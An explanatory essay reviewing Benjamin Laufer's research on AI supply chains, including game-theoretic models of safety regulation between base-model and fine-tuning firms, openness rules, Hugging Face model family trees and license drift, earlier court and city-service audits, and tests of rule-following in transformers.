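Few AI safety rules have effects that anyone can observe, so Laufer and colleagues look at older cases. In the 1990s, a court held the internet service Prodigy liable for a user's post because Prodigy moderated content, while its competitor CompuServe escaped liability because it didn't. Congress passed Section 230, which shields such services from liability as publishers, partly out of worry that these rulings would discourage moderation. But in those cases the law punished effort directly, while in the model the generalist relies on someone else's effort. Amazon's use of delivery contractors is closer to the model. Reporters documented fatal crashes involving firms that delivered for Amazon under strict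 terms, and Amazon has argued that the contractors are responsible. The paper doesn't estimate whether Amazon would have done more for safety if its contractors had faced fewer requirements.

### Limits of the model

The most important assumption may be that customers pay for safety. Without regulation, firms in the model invest in safety only because it brings in revenue. If it brought in none, they would invest nothing, and no safety floor could backfire. Floors would also cost the firms money without earning them any, so the second theorem would no longer apply. The model therefore suits risks that buyers have reason to pay to reduce, such as errors in medical software, better than it suits risks to outsiders. A company that buys a chatbot may pay little extra to stop strangers from using the same underlying model to plan a cyberattack.

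The model also treats safety as a single number, so the specialist's work can fully replace the generalist's. Laufer's own clinical example suggests otherwise, since he notes that the medical software company can't easily identify weaknesses it inherited from the base model. If the regulator could detect inherited flaws, a specialist that couldn't fix them would have to refuse a careless generalist's base model, and the generalist would have less room to cut back on safety. If the regulator checked only what the specialist can fix, the generalist could cut back unnoticed, and the real loss of safety might be larger than the game-theoretic model predicts.

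Competition among generalists could also change the results. The theorems assume a single generalist, but a specialist that can choose among several could pick the one with the safest model, which Laufer and colleagues say could plausibly reduce backfiring. Laufer's data from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, also show that more than two developers can work on a real model in succession.

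The specialist in the game can only add safety or leave it unchanged, but adapting a model could also make it less safe. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a generalist might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and that someone who fine-tunes the model could undo that training, on purpose or by accident. This could make rules for generalists ineffective even if the generalists comply fully.

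They consider three responses: direct rules for downstream developers, rules requiring upstream developers to limit the risks of modification, and a lighter approach based on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law. They expect upstream rules to be necessary, and would add targeted downstream rules where modification can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. Like Laufer, they don't want regulation to target downstream developers alone. But they're more cautious about regulating both groups, because there are so many downstream developers, from individuals to large corporations, and rules can burden small ones disproportionately. The game has one specialist and no cost of enforcement, so it doesn't capture this concern.

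### Rules about openness

Regulators also try to influence how widely developers share their models. The EU AI Act offers legal exemptions for open-source general-purpose models, so regulators need to define how open a model must be to qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper by Qiu, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, studies this choice using a model with a regulator, a generalist and a specialist. The regulator sets a threshold for what counts as open source and a penalty for falling short. The generalist decides how to release its model, and the specialist decides how much to invest in fine-tuning it.

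A stricter threshold for openness can lead to less openness if the penalty for missing it is too low. Suppose that opening a model enough to qualify would cost its developer 10 in lost profit, and the penalty for not qualifying is 6. The developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty. Raising the penalty to 12 would persuade the developer to open the model. But if the regulator then set a stricter threshold, so that qualifying cost 15, the developer would go back to paying the penalty.

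Qiu and colleagues find that the model's baseline performance determines when raising the penalty or the threshold will significantly change the generalist's release decision. A regulator that sets the same penalty and threshold for every model could therefore have a large effect on some developers and almost none on others. According to Laufer and colleagues, Fasheng Xu and three co-authors adapted the fine-tuning game to a market that competing specialists enter over time, and found that openness can backfire there as well.

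## Measurements of courts, city services, a research field and AI models

In his game-theoretic papers, Laufer works out what firms would do under stated assumptions. His empirical studies use records of what people did, such as court dockets, residents' reports of dangerous trees and the labels developers attach to AI models. These records usually show what happened but not why, so the causes he proposes are less certain than the patterns he finds.

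### Courts, trees and a research field

In his Princeton thesis, *Compounding Injustice* (2019), Laufer tested whether time in prison leads to more time in prison. He collected 12,066 summaries of 2011 cases from Philadelphia's Court of Common Pleas and used regression to compare defendants with similar records, ages and charges. Among 6,215 defendants, each extra day in the maximum sentence was associated with 0.129 more days in later sentences, or about 47 days per extra year, counted until two years after the minimum term ended. Among 1,473 people convicted only of the same drug offense, the figure was 0.094 days. Laufer saw this as evidence that incarceration causes more incarceration, but he warned that judges may have known things the dockets leave out, such as juvenile records. If judges gave longer sentences to people with serious juvenile records, those people might have been sentenced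 again even without the extra time.

The thesis also contains a theoretical model of repeated risk scoring, in which each high-risk label makes another more likely. It works like an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with k more of the same color. If k is 0.1, everyone's chance of a high-risk label stays fairly close to one half. If k is 10, people who started out identical mostly end up with a chance near 0 or 1. Laufer didn't estimate k from the Philadelphia data, so the model doesn't show how much compounding actually occurred there.

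In *End-to-end Auditing of Decision Pipelines* (2022), Laufer, Pierson and Garg studied more than 100,000 requests from New York City residents about potentially hazardous trees. The city's parks department, their partner in the project, decides whether to inspect a reported tree and whether to work on it. The method, outlined in slides published in 2023, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out*, uses machine learning to estimate each incident's risk from the report, then compares the department's choices with the best ones available given its limited capacity. The preliminary results showed disparities between census tracts in how the department allocated resources and scheduled work. Whether these were unfair depends partly on the risk estimates, since a report may omit something that an inspector knows. An audit like this also can't detect hazards that nobody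 reports. According to a separate result in the slides, residents typically take 2.5 days to report high-risk hazards in Manhattan and 4.7 in Queens, so some neighborhoods may be at a disadvantage before the department makes any decision.

For *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer and colleagues studied their own field. They classified 224 conference papers from 2018 to 2021 by topic and method, analyzed their wording and citations, and surveyed people who had written, reviewed or organized for the conference. Fairness appeared in 69% of the papers and accountability in 26%. Most of the accountability work concerned self-governance, such as auditing tools and industry standards, and little of it addressed regulation. Respondents thought the field neglected the real problems of affected communities, the role of power and capitalism, and non-Western values. Some said it concentrated too much on machine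 learning. However, only 60 of the 918 people invited took part, and none of the 54 who described their politics chose "conservative" or "libertarian". The researchers also acknowledge that they began the study convinced that the field needed more varied topics and politics. Their counts of papers are therefore better evidence than the survey, which records some members' beliefs but can't explain why the research had less influence than they wanted.

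### Family trees of AI models

Laufer's later work addressed regulation and the related question of who builds on whose models. In his fine-tuning games, one firm builds a model and one or more others adapt it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to study how adaptation happens in practice. Hamidah Oderinwale, then at McGill University, and Laufer contributed equally to the paper.

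Developers who upload a model to Hugging Face can label it with its license, languages, task and base model. Laufer and colleagues treat a declared base model as the new model's parent and link parents and children into family trees. A child may be a fine-tuned version of its parent, a quantized version (compressed by storing its numbers less precisely) or an adapter (a small add-on that changes how the parent behaves). A child can also be a merge of several parents, but merges are rare and the main analysis leaves them out.

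One of the smaller trees, that of IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 models in five generations. IBM's base model had 18 children, five fine-tuned and the rest quantized. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children.

Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but most are short. Of the 191,072 fine-tuning links in the data, 40,922 start from a model that was itself fine-tuned from an earlier one. The rest, about four-fifths, involve just two stages, as in Laufer's games. Chains of three or more models often involve different developers, which makes it harder to say who should answer for a flaw. The games are also a looser match than these proportions suggest, because they are about firms that share revenue, while many developers on Hugging Face give their work away.

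### Inheritance and mutation

Laufer and colleagues borrow their method of comparing models from evolutionary biology. They treat the text of a model's labels as its DNA. If a child has the same license as its parent, it has inherited that trait, and if it has a different one, the trait has mutated. To measure the overall resemblance between two models, they count the terms in each model's labels, give more weight to terms that few models use, and calculate

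similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two lists of weighted counts. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they share no terms.

Models from the same family were much more alike than random pairs. Surprisingly, two fine-tuned siblings were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern, because a child would differ from its parent by one set of errors, while siblings would differ from each other by two. Siblings were probably more alike because people who adapt the same model tend to change its labels in the same ways. For example, a parent might list ten languages and have a company's own license, while two developers each label their versions as English-only and MIT-licensed. The siblings would then match each other on both traits and their parent on neither. Laufer and colleagues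 found the same broad pattern with three measures of similarity, both in the labels and in the models' longer documentation.

The comparison with DNA is loose, however, because genes help build an organism, while labels only describe a model. Laufer and colleagues didn't compare the models' weights, the numbers that determine what a model does. Siblings might have similar labels because their developers used the same software, which filled in the same fields. Hugging Face has also changed which fields it offers and gave every model from before March 2022 the same creation date, which could make older models look more alike than they are.

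### Licenses, languages and documentation

Licenses changed in 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs. To see whether the changes had a direction, Laufer and colleagues checked which license in each pair of common licenses more often replaced the other. They then ordered the 20 most common licenses to match as many of these directions as possible. The best ordering matches 132 of 140 directions and 84% of the individual changes. If the changes were random, no ordering could match much more than half.

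Licenses that companies wrote for their own models, such as Google's Gemma license and Meta's Llama licenses, mostly come early in the ordering. Permissive licenses, which allow almost any use, and copyleft licenses, which require people to share adapted versions on similar terms, mostly come later. Exceptions include the very permissive MIT license, which is ninth, ahead of the license for Llama 3.3, and a non-commercial Creative Commons license, which is fourteenth.

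When developers dropped the Gemma license from a derived model, they most often used Apache 2.0 or MIT instead. Google's terms require anyone who distributes Gemma or a model derived from it to include a copy of the agreement, and they forbid some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Apache 2.0 and MIT contain no such terms, so some of these changes may violate the original license. Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal enforcement.

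That could be right, but the data don't record why anyone chose a license. Some developers may never have read the original terms. Part of the drift may also be unavoidable, because developers can easily drop Google's license when they adapt a Gemma model but have little reason to add it to an MIT-licensed one. The license also stayed the same in 85% of pairs. Even so, a company that uses its license to forbid dangerous uses can't assume that people who download an adapted version will see the restrictions.

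A model can list several languages, so a change of language can be partial. Laufer and colleagues define the mutation rate between parent i and child j as

m(i, j) = 1 − |tᵢ ∩ tⱼ| / |tᵢ ∪ tⱼ|,

which is the share of all the languages listed by either model that the two don't have in common. If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists only English, the rate is two-thirds.

Base models with large families tend to list many languages, while their descendants usually list one or a few, with a strong drift toward English. More than 75% of the models that list any language include English, and Chinese comes second at 4.4%. Laufer and colleagues think this reflects a large market for English-language products, and they note that the growing number of Chinese models has not brought a comparable drift toward Chinese. A descendant may still handle languages that its developer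 doesn't list. For example, a developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English customer-service messages may list only English because she tested nothing else, but the model may still answer well in French.

Documentation also gets shorter as models are adapted. About 67% of the models on Hugging Face had a model card, in which developers describe a model's uses, performance and risks. When parent and child both had cards, the child's was on average about half as long, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. A few extremely long cards, the longest with more than 18 million characters, may distort these averages. About 30% of adapted models had cards with the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

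The evidence about the cause is better here than for licenses. The two phrases appear in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters but not in those of merged or quantized models, which suggests that they come from software for fine-tuning and making adapters. A short card may be adequate if the parent's card is easy to find and little has changed. It is a problem if the developer left out an important change, since the parent's card can't cover someone else's later changes.

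Tasks changed in 23% of pairs, more often than licenses did. They usually moved from basic tasks, such as filling in missing words, toward generating or translating text, and then toward classification. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order may mirror the stages of building a machine-learning system.

### Gaps in the Hugging Face data

The study covers only models that developers shared on Hugging Face. It excludes closed models, which companies offer through chatbots or paid APIs without releasing the weights, so it can't show how firms adapt those models or whether their documentation becomes sparser in the same way.

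The study also misses parent models that developers didn't declare. If people who break a license are less likely to name the model they started from, the study undercounts violations. Openly related models can also end up in different families. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are two sizes of the same Chinese model, but each starts its own family because its developer released it as a separate base model.

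A model with a large family doesn't necessarily have many users. The model with the most children was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, but the most downloaded was a detector of explicit images. Download counts are also a weak guide to use, because a single download might sit unused on a laptop or go into a product with millions of users. To learn which adapted models affect the most people, researchers would need records from the companies that run them.

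The data are also a single snapshot, so they show how child models differ from their parents but not how developers' habits have changed. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes a year of shifts in competition, geography and technical trends, so some of the proportions may already be out of date. NeurIPS included *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* in its 2025 programme, and Laufer's January 2026 CV lists the paper as under revision at PNAS. No journal appears to have published it since.

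### A controlled test of rule-following

In *Measuring Rule-Following in Language Models* (2025), Laufer and Kleinberg ran a controlled experiment, whereas the Hugging Face data had only let Laufer observe choices that developers had already made. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on synthetic languages with known rules, then measured how well the output complied. They wrote each rule as a deterministic finite automaton, an abstract machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. The rule that a string must contain an even number of a's, for example, needs two states, even and odd. The prefixes "b" and "aba" both lead to the even state, so the same endings are valid after each, and a model that has learned the rule should treat them alike. It should treat "ab" differently, because adding an "a" makes that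 string valid but makes "b" invalid. Under Laufer and Kleinberg's definition, a model matches an automaton if its predictions differ by at most ε after prefixes that lead to the same state, and by at least δ after prefixes that lead to different states, measured on the endings that the automaton treats differently.

Kleinberg co-wrote an earlier paper based on the same theory, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), which includes tests of transformers trained on the board game Othello. One test measured whether a model treats different move sequences as equivalent when they lead to the same state. A transformer trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 out of 1, while one trained on championship games scored 0. Researchers can make such comparisons because they choose the training data and know the exact rules of the game. Testing a rule against hateful language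 this way would be much harder, because someone would first have to specify exactly which sentences break it.
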